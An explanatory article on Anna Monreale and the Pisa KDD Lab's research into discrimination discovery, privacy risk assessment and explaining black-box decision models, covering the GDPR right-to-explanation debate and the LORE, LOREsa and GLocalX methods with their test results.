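# Anna Monreale and the Pisa KDD Lab on meaningful explanations of black-box AI

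## Up to early 2018: the Pisa laboratory, opaque models and the new data protection law

Anna Monreale is a computer scientist at the University of Pisa. She works on privacy in data mining, the search for patterns in large collections of records, and on explainable AI, the study of how to make the decisions of machine-learning systems understandable. In 2018 and 2019 she and her colleagues at Pisa argued that people who face automated decisions about credit, work or health need explanations they can use, and that European data protection law would be ineffective without technology to produce those explanations.

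Monreale received her doctorate from Pisa in June 2011 with a dissertation on privacy by design, the practice of building privacy protection into a system from the start (University of Pisa, *About Me*). She became an associate professor in December 2020 (Monreale, 2025, *Anna Monreale's Curriculum Vitae*). She is also vice-coordinator of Italy's national doctorate in AI for society. Since 2008 she has belonged to the Knowledge Discovery and Data Mining Laboratory (KDD Lab), led by Dino Pedreschi and Fosca Giannotti. *Trustworthy AI at KDD Lab* (Giannotti, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) describes the lab as a joint group of the university, the Scuola Normale Superiore, and ISTI-CNR, an institute of Italy's National Research Council.

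### Discrimination and privacy

The lab worked on discrimination before it turned to explanation. *Discrimination-aware data mining* (Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, 2008) showed that deleting sensitive attributes such as race from a set of records does not guarantee fair decisions, because other knowledge can substitute for them. *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery* (Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini, 2010) extended this work and illustrated the method with a small credit example.

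The method extracts if-then rules from past decisions. A rule's confidence is the share of records meeting its conditions that also have its outcome. Suppose 25% of applicants in New York City have a bad credit rating, but 75% of black applicants there do. Adding race to the rule's conditions triples its confidence. The analyst sets a limit on this increase in advance, and a rule that reaches the limit counts as discriminatory.

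The file often has no column for race. Suppose that 95% of applicants from one neighbourhood have the bad rating, and that census data put the black share of the neighbourhood at 80%. Even if all five of every 100 applicants without the bad rating were black, 75 of the 80 black applicants still received it. That is about 94%, or about 3.7 times the city's rate. This is redlining, the refusal of credit by postcode, and the calculation detects it without any record of race. The result is more a lead for an auditor than proof of unlawful treatment, since income or past defaults may explain part of the gap unless the analyst includes them in the rule.

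Ruggieri and colleagues also warned that a model trained on past decisions can learn the prejudices in them and turn them into general rules hidden inside a classifier. They noted a similarity to privacy research, where an attacker combines an anonymous file with outside knowledge to identify the people in it.

Monreale studied that attack. In *PRUDEnce*, Pratesi, Monreale and colleagues (2018) built a system for organisations that want to share some of the personal data they hold with a service developer. The developer first states what data the service needs. The data holder then prepares several versions of the data, for instance with locations rounded to a 500-metre or 1,000-metre grid, and lists possible attacks. The system simulates those attacks on every person in every version. For a driver who visited three places, it simulates an attacker who knows any one of them, any two, or all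 three, and measures the probability that the attacker finds the driver's record. The holder compares that risk with the amount of data that would remain at each level of tolerated risk, and picks a version. It then alters or removes only the records above the risk threshold, measures the risk again and hands over the data.

The authors tested PRUDEnce on a month of GPS traces from tens of thousands of private cars. They offered it as help with the impact assessment required by Article 35 of the new data protection law, but acknowledged that it leaves out other parts of that assessment, such as the analysis of costs. They preferred measuring risk to using differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise in return for a mathematical guarantee, because the noise can spoil data that nobody could have exploited anyway. However, PRUDEnce's figures hold only for the attacks its users have listed,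 and the authors say that listing the attacks is critical and takes expertise.

### What it means to explain a black box

A bank might use a machine-learning model to decide on loans. The model has learned from thousands of earlier cases to map an applicant's income, debts and payment history to one of two outcomes, grant or refuse. It is a black box if an observer does not know its internals, or knows them but cannot make sense of them, as with the weights of a large neural network.

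When a bank refuses an applicant, she may want to know why. A local explanation covers only her case, for example that she was refused because her income was below 20,000 euros and she had missed more than one payment. A global explanation covers how the model decides every case, perhaps as a decision tree, which is a chart of successive tests that lead to an outcome.

One way to get either is a surrogate, a simple model trained to imitate the black box. If $b$ is the bank's model, $c$ the surrogate and $X$ a set of $n$ applications, a simple measure of fidelity is the share of cases on which the two agree:

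$$\text{fidelity}(c,b) = \frac{1}{n}\,\bigl|\{x \in X : c(x) = b(x)\}\bigr|$$

Accuracy, by contrast, compares a model's predictions with what happened, such as whether borrowers repaid. A surrogate that matches the bank's model on 950 of 1,000 applications has a fidelity of 95%. Its fidelity can be this high even if the bank's model is badly biased, because the surrogate copies the bias. For the other 50 applications, the surrogate gives reasons for a decision the bank did not make.

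Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) organised this vocabulary in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*. They began with cases of harm and error. In the 1970s and 1980s, a London medical school screened applicants with a program that held no data on ethnicity but inferred it from surnames and places of birth, and marked people down for it. An image classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. In a study of 500,000 credit records, 29% of consumers had scores that differed by at least fifty points among three American agencies.

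The survey then sorted the scattered literature by the problem each method solves. There are four:

- Model explanation. Given a black box $b$ and a dataset $D$, find a readable model $c_g$ that imitates $b$ across all cases and from which one can derive a global explanation. For the bank, this could be a decision tree that reproduces its lending decisions.
- Outcome explanation. Given $b$, $D$ and one record $x$, find a readable model $c_l$ that imitates $b$ well enough to give the reasons for $b(x)$. The refused applicant gets a rule for her own case, and nobody has to explain the rest of the model.
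- Model inspection. Given $b$ and $D$, produce a picture or text that shows some property of the black box, such as a curve of how the chance of refusal moves as income rises. No readable substitute for the model results.
- Transparent design. Given only $D$, train a model that people can read from the start, so that the bank never has a black box to explain.

The survey calls the first three reverse engineering. Only the bank can choose a transparent design, but an outsider such as the applicant can, at least in principle, attempt reverse engineering. In practice, this depends partly on whether she may query the black box at will and whether she knows all the features it uses. The survey set both questions aside because it found too little material on them. A refused applicant usually has one decision and a partial idea of the inputs.

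The survey also found that researchers mostly judged how understandable an explanation was by its size, measured as the number of conditions in a rule or the depth of a tree. None of the works it reviewed included real experiments on how long people needed to understand an explanation.

### What the regulation provides

The European Union adopted its *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, on 27 April 2016, and it became applicable on 25 May 2018. It replaced a 1995 directive that member states had to write into their own laws. The GDPR binds directly and carries fines of up to 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

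Articles 13 and 14 of the law require an organisation to inform people when it collects their data from them or obtains it from someone else, and Article 15 lets people request the information themselves. Under a clause that appears in all three, people subject to automated decisions of the kind described in Article 22 must receive "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing.

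Article 22, headed *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still provide safeguards that at least let the person obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

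Those safeguards do not mention an "explanation". Recital 71, in the preamble, repeats the safeguards of Article 22 almost word for word and adds a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". It gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of an automated decision.

### The dispute of 2016 and 2017

Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, argued that the law would in effect let people ask for an explanation of an algorithmic decision about them. They based this on the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved", read together with the safeguards of Article 22. They thought an adequate explanation must at least show how input features relate to predictions, so that one could ask which features matter most or whether belonging to a minority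 changes the chance of getting a loan.

They also considered how far the articles address three obstacles to transparency. First, companies conceal their procedures, which the duty to inform partly counters. Second, most people cannot read code, but Article 12 requires intelligible language. Third, the mathematics of a model with very many variables may not fit human reasoning at all, and they looked to computer scientists to address this.

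In 2017, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* that this confused two kinds of explanation. A lender can describe how its scoring system works in general, including the types of data it considers and how the score is used. It can also explain one person's score by giving the data and weights that produced it. Only the general description is possible before a decision is made. Wachter and colleagues accepted that the GDPR requires the general description, calling this a "right to be informed", but denied that it requires the individual explanation.

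They examined each possible legal basis for a right to an explanation. Article 22 lists minimum safeguards, but explanation is not among them. Recital 71 includes it, but recitals guide the interpretation of a law and, under European Court of Justice case law, cannot themselves create a rule. The omission from Article 22 seemed deliberate, because the European Parliament had proposed a binding right to an explanation in the article itself, while the Council's draft put it in a recital, and the final text followed the Council.

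Articles 13 and 14 fail because the organisation must give notice when it collects the data, before there is any decision to explain. Article 15 is harder to dismiss, since a person can invoke it at any time, including after a refusal. Wachter and colleagues relied on its wording, which matches that of the notice articles and refers to "envisaged" consequences. They also relied on two decades of practice under the old directive, when people had generally learned something about how a system worked but little or nothing about the decision in their own case.

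This is the weakest part of their argument. They conceded that the words of Article 15 alone could not settle the matter, and that courts might later interpret the "suitable measures" in Article 22 as requiring an explanation. They did not oppose explanations as policy. They feared the regulation would be ineffective and proposed changes to strengthen it.

Others read the same articles more broadly. Malgieri and Comandé, in *Why a Right to Legibility of Automated Decision-Making Exists* (2017), read Articles 13 to 15 and Article 22 as one system. They took "meaningful information" to require that people can actually understand the processing, which they called legibility. Selbst and Powles, in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017), agreed that no single provision is called a "right to explanation", but argued that the right was real and derived it from the text of Articles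 13 to 15. Edwards and Veale, in *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), were closer to Wachter and colleagues. They read Article 22 mainly as a right to stop the processing until a human reviews the decision, and thought the texts too unclear to support a firm right to explanation.

In October 2017 the EU's data protection authorities adopted guidelines, revised the following February, under which a company should find simple ways to tell people the rationale or the criteria behind a decision but need not disclose the full algorithm. A commentary from SCL, a British society for technology law, pointed out the difficulty that a company can tell people its criteria only if it knows them, so to that extent its algorithm may not be a black box.

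In their survey, Guidotti and colleagues did not take sides among the lawyers. They quoted the regulation as promising "meaningful explanations of the logic involved", where the official text has "information", and the lab repeated the wording in 2023. The slip favours the broader reading on the disputed point. Their main claim was that without a technology to explain black boxes, the right to an explanation would remain a "dead letter". That claim does not depend on the misquotation, since a bank that cannot interpret its own model will struggle to give even the criteria.

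## 2018 and 2019: the case for meaningful explanations

Monreale and her colleagues developed the "dead letter" claim into a research programme in two position papers. The longer one, *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues, 2018), appeared in June 2018, a month after the GDPR became applicable. *Meaningful Explanations of Black Box AI Decision Systems* (Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues, 2019) followed in the Blue Sky track of the AAAI conference, which accepts research visions rather than finished results.

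### Who needs explanations

The authors read the law as giving a person subject to an automated decision a right to an explanation. Companies also have reason to want explanations, because a firm that builds machine learning into cars or medical products may be liable if a component has learned something spurious, such as recognising an object by its background. Scientists who rely on a model need to let colleagues examine its reasoning, as they would any other part of a discovery. Society has an interest too, because a model trained on human decisions can learn the prejudices in them.

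The 2018 paper illustrates the last danger with COMPAS, a secret commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica had found that, among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated black defendants as high risk twice as often as white ones. ProPublica also built a simple model of the scores and concluded that COMPAS depends on race. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, rejected that conclusion in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She pointed out that a simple model can imitate COMPAS well by using race as a stand-in for age and criminal history, which are correlated with it. Her objection does not apply to the difference in error rates, which is the finding the Pisa paper cited. She added that COMPAS is not a machine-learning model, and that people could probably understand it if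 its owner published it. If so, publishing it would do more to make it understandable than any explanation technology.

Pedreschi and colleagues also reused their survey's example of consumers whose credit scores differed by at least fifty points between agencies. Such a gap can cost a borrower tens of thousands of dollars over the life of a mortgage. They inferred that the scores either contain undisclosed biases or are highly arbitrary. The agencies might also hold different records. A borrower with an explanation of each score could tell which of these caused the gap.

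The authors wanted the people affected by a system, its developers, regulators and civil rights groups to be able to find out:

- how the system works on the inputs that the user provides
- which features matter most
- whether the system uses latent features, which it infers without asking for them
- how it reached a specific decision, and for what reasons
- how the user could get a better decision in the future

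An auditor would have broader questions, such as why the system rejects people with a certain profile, or which rules may discriminate against a minority. Monreale and her colleagues doubted that a long list of rules would answer these questions, so they planned reasoning tools that would turn each one into a search through the rules.

### Testing the "dead letter" claim

Both papers add a second possibility to the survey's claim: without the technology, the right would either remain a dead letter or "just outlaw" many opaque systems. The reasoning seems to be that if nobody can explain a model, the authorities must either ignore the right or ban the model.

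This assumes that the law requires an explanation of the individual decision, which Wachter and colleagues denied. If a general description is enough, a bank can give one for an opaque model and keep using it. The wording of the position papers obscures this assumption, because they quote the GDPR almost correctly, as "meaningful information of the logic involved", but present this as a "right of explanation". *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021), which Monreale did not co-author, repeated the misquotation from the lab's 2018 survey. The phrase "meaningful explanations" in the title of the 2019 paper combines an adjective from the GDPR's articles with a noun from the recital.

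The claim also leaves out a third possibility, that an organisation replaces its opaque model with a readable one. SCHUFA, the German credit agency, now offers a score of 100 to 999 points based on twelve criteria. A consumer receives points for each criterion and can add them up herself. SCHUFA intends the score to replace six older industry-specific scores. In mid-2026, about 25% of the companies that had used the industry scores were using the new one, and the agency expected about 50% by the end of the year.

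The change is incomplete in other ways too. SCHUFA still works with scores that consumers cannot see, according to n-tv's *Bericht* (2026). Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026) reported that companies can get additional credit data on request, though SCHUFA denies that it is opaque. In October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice was examining how fully SCHUFA must explain its calculations to the people it scores, according to n-tv's *Wie entsteht mein Schufa-Score?* (2026).

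### Explanation by design and black box explanation

Monreale and her colleagues divided the technical task into two problems. In explanation by design (XbD), a developer has the training data and must produce a decision model together with its explanation, as when a bank builds its own credit model. In black box explanation (BBX), someone must reconstruct an explanation for a model that others built, using only its decisions. An outside auditor of the bank would face this second problem, knowing neither the training data nor the model's internals.

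Explanation by design (XbD) allows any kind of model, even an unreadable one such as a deep neural network. Pedreschi and colleagues wanted to preserve "the liberty of the data scientist" to choose the model. The explanation would be another check on the model's quality, alongside accuracy tests, and another document to deliver with it. The lab did not use the term consistently. *The AI Black Box Explanation Problem*, a short 2019 article by Guidotti, Monreale and Pedreschi, described the aim of XbD as a "transparent" model.

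### Rudin's objection

Rudin wanted to restrict the liberty that the Pisa authors defended. She proposed that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid black boxes when an interpretable model performs equally well. The 2019 paper does not cite her, so its remark about liberty is a rival position, not a direct reply.

Part of Rudin's case concerns fidelity. If an explanation matched the black box perfectly, the black box would be unnecessary. Any real explanation is therefore wrong in some cases, and the person reading it cannot tell whether hers is one of them. Even where the predictions agree, the explanation may rely on different features from the model. Rudin also noted that the GDPR does not make clear whether an explanation has to be accurate, complete or faithful. This is a problem for the "dead letter" argument, because a bank with the new technology could send every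 applicant a plausible explanation and leave her no better informed. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) defends such methods but describes a study that gives critics some evidence for this worry, in which the methods produced reassuring explanations even for untrained models.

Her other main argument is that a black box is often no more accurate than a readable model, at least on tables of meaningful features such as income and age. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but a list of three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well on data from Broward County, Florida. In a 2018 competition, the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it, and Rudin reports that readable models performed just as well.

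Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, found a small performance gap between black boxes and a readable model on 13 real datasets. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Four types of black box averaged 0.917, and a readable model that adds up one curve per feature averaged 0.900. Whether the difference of 0.017 justifies an opaque model depends on the decision, and the gap on any particular dataset may differ from the average.

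On credit data, Rudin has a good case against using a black box by default, and explanation by design loses much of its purpose if a readable model is accurate enough. Her argument is weaker against black box explanation. An applicant who is refused credit cannot choose the bank's model, and without a mandate like the one Rudin proposes, the bank may prefer to keep the model secret.

### Four requirements and three assumptions

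Monreale and her co-authors set four requirements for an explanation method. It should be model-agnostic, so that it works on any black box. It should be based on logic, so that people with different expertise can understand its explanations and reason with them. It should explain both individual cases and the model as a whole, and it should have high fidelity. They found no existing method that met all four. A single set of rules for a whole model tended to be either too crude to match it or too long to read, while purely local methods gave no overall picture.

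Their proposal was to start with local explanations and combine them. It depends on three assumptions:

- H1, logic explanations: the language of an explanation should be as close as possible to the language of reasoning, which the authors take to be logic.
- H2, local explanations: a model's decision boundary, the line between cases it accepts and cases it refuses, may be very complex overall, but near any particular case it is probably simple.
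- H3, explanation composition: similar cases probably have similar explanations, which one can merge into slightly more general ones.

H1 is partly a claim about psychology, and neither paper tests it on people. In their 2019 article, Guidotti and colleagues acknowledged that widely adopted solutions would need help from philosophy and cognitive psychology.

The authors defended H2 and H3 with an argument about overfitting, which happens when a model fits the peculiarities of its training data and then does badly on new cases. They argued that if the boundary is complicated around every applicant in the bank's data, the model is probably overfitted. Since the method is meant for good models, the boundary must be simple around at least one applicant. They argued similarly that a model is probably overfitted if any two applicants have very different explanations.

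Even if this is right, it shows only that the boundary is simple around some applicants, and H2 needs it to be simple around nearly all. A model could predict well with a boundary that is simple around the 95% of applicants who are clearly good or bad risks and complicated around the other 5%. Those 5% may include many of the people who want to contest a refusal.

The link between complexity and overfitting is also uncertain. According to *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary* (2022), Guan and Loew's *Analysis of Generalizability of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) found that networks with more complex decision boundaries tended to do worse on new data, which supports the Pisa authors. But *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) argues that a complex boundary need not mean a more complex classifier in the statistical sense, and that a model may need one to withstand small changes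 to its inputs. Guidotti and colleagues gave another reason for caution in the lab's own survey, noting that neural networks can fit randomly labelled images and that conventional theory does not explain why the same networks do well on real ones.

A mathematical result from 2025 makes H2 more important still. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, asked what an applicant learns about a model from an explanation of her own case. Let $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$ be the set of all models that the bank could be using, given that it refused her. Let $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ be those that would also give her the same explanation. The explanation is informative if the second set is less complex than the first:

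$$\mathrm{Rad}(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}) < \mathrm{Rad}(\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}})$$

Here $\mathrm{Rad}$ is Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the models in a set can fit random noise. Anchors, a kind of local if-then rule, are provably not informative if the applicant knows only that the model is a decision tree of some size. They become informative if she knows the tree is shallow.

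So a rule can be true of one applicant and reveal almost nothing else about the model, unless something like H2 is already known to hold. Günther and colleagues suggest that a developer could help by attesting that an explanation holds throughout the neighbourhood of the case. The Pisa method already queries the black box in that neighbourhood, so it could at least report how well its rule matched the black box there.

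### From local rules to a global explanation

For each record, the method asks the black box to decide many similar cases, and then trains a small readable model on the answers to get a rule. In the 2018 test the rules came from Anchor, a method by other researchers, and from LORE, the lab's own. The method then combines them:

1. Begin with the set of all local rules.
2. Find the two rules that are closest together.
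3. Replace them with a more general rule that covers both.
4. Record the merger in a tree diagram, at a height equal to the distance between the two rules.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until one rule remains.

The distance depends on which records each rule covers, meaning the records that satisfy all its conditions. If rule $e$ covers the set $A$ and rule $e'$ covers the set $A'$, their Jaccard distance is

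$$d(e,e') = 1 - \frac{|A \cap A'|}{|A \cup A'|}$$

Suppose one rule covers records {1, 2, 3, 4} and another covers {2, 3, 4, 5}. They share three of the five records, so the distance is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. The distance ranges from 0 for rules with the same coverage to 1 for rules with no records in common.

The last step is to cut the tree. Cutting nearer the top leaves fewer, more general rules. The authors scored each possible cut with the Bayesian Information Criterion, which rewards fidelity and penalises the number of rules, and kept the collection with the best score. In their 2019 article, Guidotti and colleagues instead used the trade-off between simplicity and fidelity to decide when to stop merging.

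Merging rules also has risks, because the distance between two rules depends only on which applicants they cover, not on their reasons. If the four unemployed applicants are also the only four without savings, the distance between a rule about unemployment and a rule about savings is 0, even though an applicant would need to do different things to satisfy the bank.

A merged rule can also cover people whom the original rules did not. In an example from the 2018 paper, one rule refuses credit if the credit balance is at most 200 and the checking balance at most 300. Another refuses it if the credit balance is at most 300 and the checking balance at most 200. The paper merges them into a single rule that refuses credit if, for some $a$ between 200 and 300, the credit balance is at most $a$ and the checking balance at most $500-a$. It suggests that $a$ may reveal a latent feature. But the merged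 rule also covers an applicant with 250 in each balance, whom neither original rule covered. One would have to query the black box again to learn whether it refuses her.

*Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations* (2020) raises a further objection to clustering local rules into a tree. Such methods usually generate each rule independently, so neighbouring cases may get inconsistent explanations before the rules are merged. This would violate H3 even if the black box treated those cases alike.

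The authors reported one preliminary result, on a dataset of more than 10,000 people with the features that COMPAS uses. They trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to separate people at high risk from those at low or medium risk. Merging reduced the local rules from about 600 to about 50, with fidelity comparable to that of the full set and of a single decision tree trained on all the data. The reduction was clearest with rules from LORE.

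Pedreschi and colleagues called this "remarkably promising", but also described their design choices as "first-cut" and asked for far more testing. They had explained their own random forest, not COMPAS, and they gave no fidelity figures. Fifty rules may still be too many for a defendant or a judge to take in. The result also came from only one black box, and models that fit the same data equally well can have different explanations. For this reason, *CFIRE* (2025), a later method for combining local explanations, was tested on 50 black boxes per task.

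### Plans for data and causes

An outsider who cannot query a model needs records of its decisions. The Pisa researchers proposed "watchdog platforms" where people would pool the automated decisions they had received, with their privacy protected, until there was enough evidence to reconstruct the model's logic. This could give individuals some of the information that large companies hold about them. However, people who have been refused may be more likely to contribute, which could make the resulting rules misrepresent the model. In the 2019 paper, the researchers also wanted users to judge on such a platform whether the explanations were clear and useful. They proposed trials in health care, tax fraud and car insurance.

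They also wanted to move from statistical explanations to causal ones. Suppose a bank's model considers only income, but applicants with low incomes also tend to have missed payments. A rule that cites missed payments could fit the model's decisions well, but a low-income applicant who cleared her arrears would still be refused. With access to the model, one can check for this by changing the payment history, keeping income the same and seeing whether the decision changes. They planned to use causal inference to choose such queries, and noted that few researchers had yet applied it to explaining machine learning.

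Pedreschi and colleagues ended the 2019 paper by asking whether explanations from their programme would help put the GDPR's right into practice, help industry develop services and products that use AI, and reveal new forms of discrimination against new vulnerable groups.

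## 2018 to 2025: explaining decisions with logic rules

The plan in the position papers was to build up from rules for single decisions, so the lab needed a good way to produce such rules. Guidotti, Monreale, Pedreschi and three colleagues (2018) proposed one, called LORE, in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*. LORE explains yes-or-no decisions made from a table of features. It assumes that logic suits explanations (H1) and that a model's boundary is probably simple near any one case (H2).

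### How LORE works

Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan to a 22-year-old clerk who has an income of 800 and no car. LORE first generates about 1,000 similar, fictional applicants with a genetic algorithm, a search procedure that imitates evolution. The goal is a set of applicants of whom the model would refuse half and accept half.

The search starts with 500 copies of the applicant. In each of ten generations, the algorithm selects the cases with the best scores, swaps feature values between some of them and replaces other values at random. It runs twice, with a different scoring function each time. If $x$ is the real applicant, $z$ an invented one and $b$ the bank's model, the functions are

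$$\text{fitness}_{=}(z) = I[b(z)=b(x)] + (1-d(x,z)) - I[z=x]$$

$$\text{fitness}_{\neq}(z) = I[b(z)\neq b(x)] + (1-d(x,z)) - I[z=x]$$

Here $I$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and $d$ is a distance between 0 and 1. An invented applicant at a distance of 0.1 whom the bank also refuses scores 1.9 on the first function and 0.9 on the second. The last term lowers the score of exact copies of the real applicant. Together, the two runs produce many invented applicants close to her, including both ones the bank refuses and ones it accepts.

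LORE then trains a decision tree on the invented applicants and the bank's decisions about them. The path that the real applicant follows through the tree gives the factual rule: the bank refuses her because she is at most 25, is a clerk and earns at most 900. To find counterfactual rules, LORE takes every path that ends in "grant" and counts the conditions she fails. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, in *Factual and Counterfactual Explanations for Black-Box Decision Making*, the 2019 journal version of the paper, give four such paths:

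| Path to "grant" | Conditions she fails | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Age at most 25, clerk, income above 900 | income | 1 |
| Age above 17 and at most 25, employer | job | 1 |
| Age above 25, income at most 1,500, has a car | age, car | 2 |
| Age above 25, income above 1,500 | age, income | 2 |

LORE keeps the paths with the lowest count, so its explanation would be that she could get the loan if her income were above 900 or if she were an employer. The 2018 text misprints the outcome of these two rules as "deny", which the journal version corrects to "grant".

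The count is a crude measure of effort, since becoming an employer counts the same as earning slightly over 100 more. LORE also assumes unlimited queries to the black box, which the authors thought realistic in court or for a company testing its own product. One explanation takes about 10,000 queries, because LORE runs ten generations of 500 cases twice. In the lab's tests, LORE also drew its random values from the records of the other people whose decisions it was explaining.

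### The lab's own tests

Guidotti and colleagues tested LORE on three public datasets about people. The *adult* dataset has 48,842 records and asks whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. *Compas* has the features used to score over 10,000 defendants, and *german* has 1,000 borrowers with good or bad credit. On each dataset they trained three kinds of black box: a random forest, a neural network and a support vector machine, which looks for the widest gap between two classes. They averaged the agreement between LORE's tree and the black box over all the datasets and models:

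| Cases on which they compared the two | Agreement |
|---|---|
| The invented neighbours that trained the tree | 0.993 |
| The person's own case | 0.962 |
| Cases that meet the factual rule | 0.959 |
| Cases that meet a counterfactual rule | 0.756 |
| The person's case, changed as a counterfactual rule advises | 0.588 |

The first figure is the paper's measure of fidelity. It is the least informative, because the tree was trained on those same cases and the black box's answers to them.

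The last figure matters most to someone who wants a better decision. The tree always predicts the opposite outcome for the changed case, so the advice fails if the black box doesn't, which happened about 41% of the time. One likely reason is that LORE makes the smallest change that satisfies the rule, such as an income just over 900. This puts the applicant beside the tree's boundary, where a small error in the boundary can make the advice wrong.

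Four simpler ways of choosing neighbours did worse on this measure, with agreement between 0.349 and 0.501. The genetic algorithm made less difference to the factual side. Random neighbours with the two outcomes rebalanced scored 0.968 on the person's own case, slightly better than LORE.

The journal version reports better results for the changed cases, with agreement of 0.78 on *german* and 0.87 on *compas*. It gives no figure for *adult*, by far the largest of the three datasets, so it is unclear how much the overall average improved.

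The tests gave H2 some support. A single tree for the whole *compas* dataset was 12 levels deep and agreed with the black box in 90% of individual cases. LORE's local trees averaged fewer than five levels and agreed with it in 94%.

The paper also compares LORE with LIME, an earlier method by other researchers. LIME generates random cases around the person's own and fits a linear model to them, so its explanation is a list of features with weights. LORE agreed with the black box on the person's own case clearly more often in six of the nine combinations of dataset and model. It did best against LIME on random forests, for example scoring 0.941 to LIME's 0.826 on *compas*. LIME did better on two of the neural networks. It had a perfect score on *german*, against 0.980 for LORE, and scored 0.998 on *adult*, against 0.918 for LORE, which means LORE would explain the wrong decision to about eight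 in every hundred people there.

The lab also claimed that LORE's rules are easier to understand than LIME's weights. For instance, a weight of 0.11 for the length of a loan means that a longer loan would have lowered the predicted probability of one outcome by 0.11 on average. The claim is plausible, but the lab had not tested it on people and left such experiments for future work.

Anchor, a rule-based successor to LIME, adds conditions to a rule until it estimates that at least 95% of similar cases meeting them get the same outcome. It offers no counterfactual rules. The lab ran Anchor and LORE ten times each on the same cases and measured how much the features in the rules overlapped from run to run. LORE was more stable in all nine combinations, but its lead ranged from large (0.82 against 0.32) to negligible (0.71 against 0.70). Even with an overlap of 0.7, an applicant who asked twice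 could get somewhat different reasons. Guidotti and colleagues acknowledged that Anchor's rules were more precise, but considered stability and generality essential for people to accept a method.

### A more stable version

The European Research Council funded much of the lab's later work through a project called XAI ("Science and technology for the explanation of AI decision making"). Giannotti led the project, which ended in September 2025. The grant helped pay for the journal version of LORE and for two later methods, LOREsa and ILLUME.

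Guidotti, Monreale and their colleagues described LOREsa, a stable and actionable version of LORE, in *Stable and Actionable Explanations of Black-box Models*, which appeared online in 2022 and in print in 2024. To improve stability, LOREsa generates five sets of neighbours instead of one, trains a tree on each and merges the five trees into one. If the merged tree disagrees with the black box about the person's own case, LOREsa starts again.

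To make the advice usable, LOREsa lets the user list features that cannot change and discards any counterfactual rule that would change them. In an example from the earlier papers, LORE's explanation for a high-risk score on *compas* was that the defendant was Black, was under 40 and had reoffended before, and that the score would be lower if he were over 40 or white. The defendant cannot act on such a rule, though it could alert a judge to bias.

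On *adult*, locking age, race, sex, marital status and country of origin reduced the average number of counterfactual rules per person from 2.9 to 1.8 and raised the average number of changes each rule required from 1.3 to 2.2. If the list of locked features is incomplete, a rule can still require a change the person cannot make. In one example, a neural network had classed a 20-year-old Black man as high risk. With his age, race and sex locked, one of the remaining rules called for fewer prior arrests, which he cannot change either.

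LOREsa also addresses the problem of advice that fails. When it turns a counterfactual rule into a specific changed case, it first runs that case through the black box and withholds it if the outcome stays the same. This check is sensible and takes little extra computation, since the method already queries the black box. However, it covers only the specific case, and the rule may still be wrong for other people who satisfy it.

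The authors tested LOREsa on ten datasets of tabular records and four kinds of black box. It improved on LORE in several ways:

| Average result | LORE | LOREsa | Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instability between similar cases (lower is better) | 0.123 | 0.073 | 0.174 |
| Instability between runs on the same case (lower is better) | 0.259 | 0.107 | 0.651 |
| Conditions in the factual rule | 4.9 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
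| Share of neighbours that the rule covers | 0.492 | 0.742 | 0.284 |
| Precision of the rule | 0.993 | 0.772 | 0.912 |

The last row shows that LOREsa has lower precision than Anchor. Precision is the share of neighbours meeting a rule that get the outcome it states, so for LOREsa almost a quarter of them get the other outcome. According to the paper's text, LOREsa beats Anchor on both coverage and precision, but the paper's own table contradicts this for precision. An appendix reports precision of 0.96 or higher on *adult*, *compas* and *german*, so the lower precision may come mainly from the other datasets.

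The authors also tried a variant that pools the five sets of neighbours, labels them with the five trees and trains one new tree on the result. Its precision was 0.998 and its instability between similar cases was 0.083, only slightly worse than LOREsa's. Its rules covered fewer neighbours (0.485) and were about one condition longer. For a person who wants to know why she was refused, this variant looks better, because a general rule is of little use to her if it is often wrong.

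LOREsa is also slow. An explanation took about 316 seconds on average, and the genetic search used most of that time. For support vector machines, LOREsa took about 8 seconds on *compas* and 62 on *adult*, compared with 1.5 and 3.1 for LIME. The authors noted that the search could run in parallel, but that it may generate unrealistic people because it ignores links between features such as age and education.

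### From local rules to whole models

In *GLocalX* (2021), Setzu, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues built a full method from the 2018 plan to merge local rules. They reported that the method accurately imitated several black boxes with small, simple models and performed as well as the best methods that build a global explanation directly.

Setzu and colleagues concluded that a model can often be both accurate and understandable, even with many features. This supports the lab's technical plan, but also Rudin's case against black boxes, since a bank could use the rules to make its decisions.

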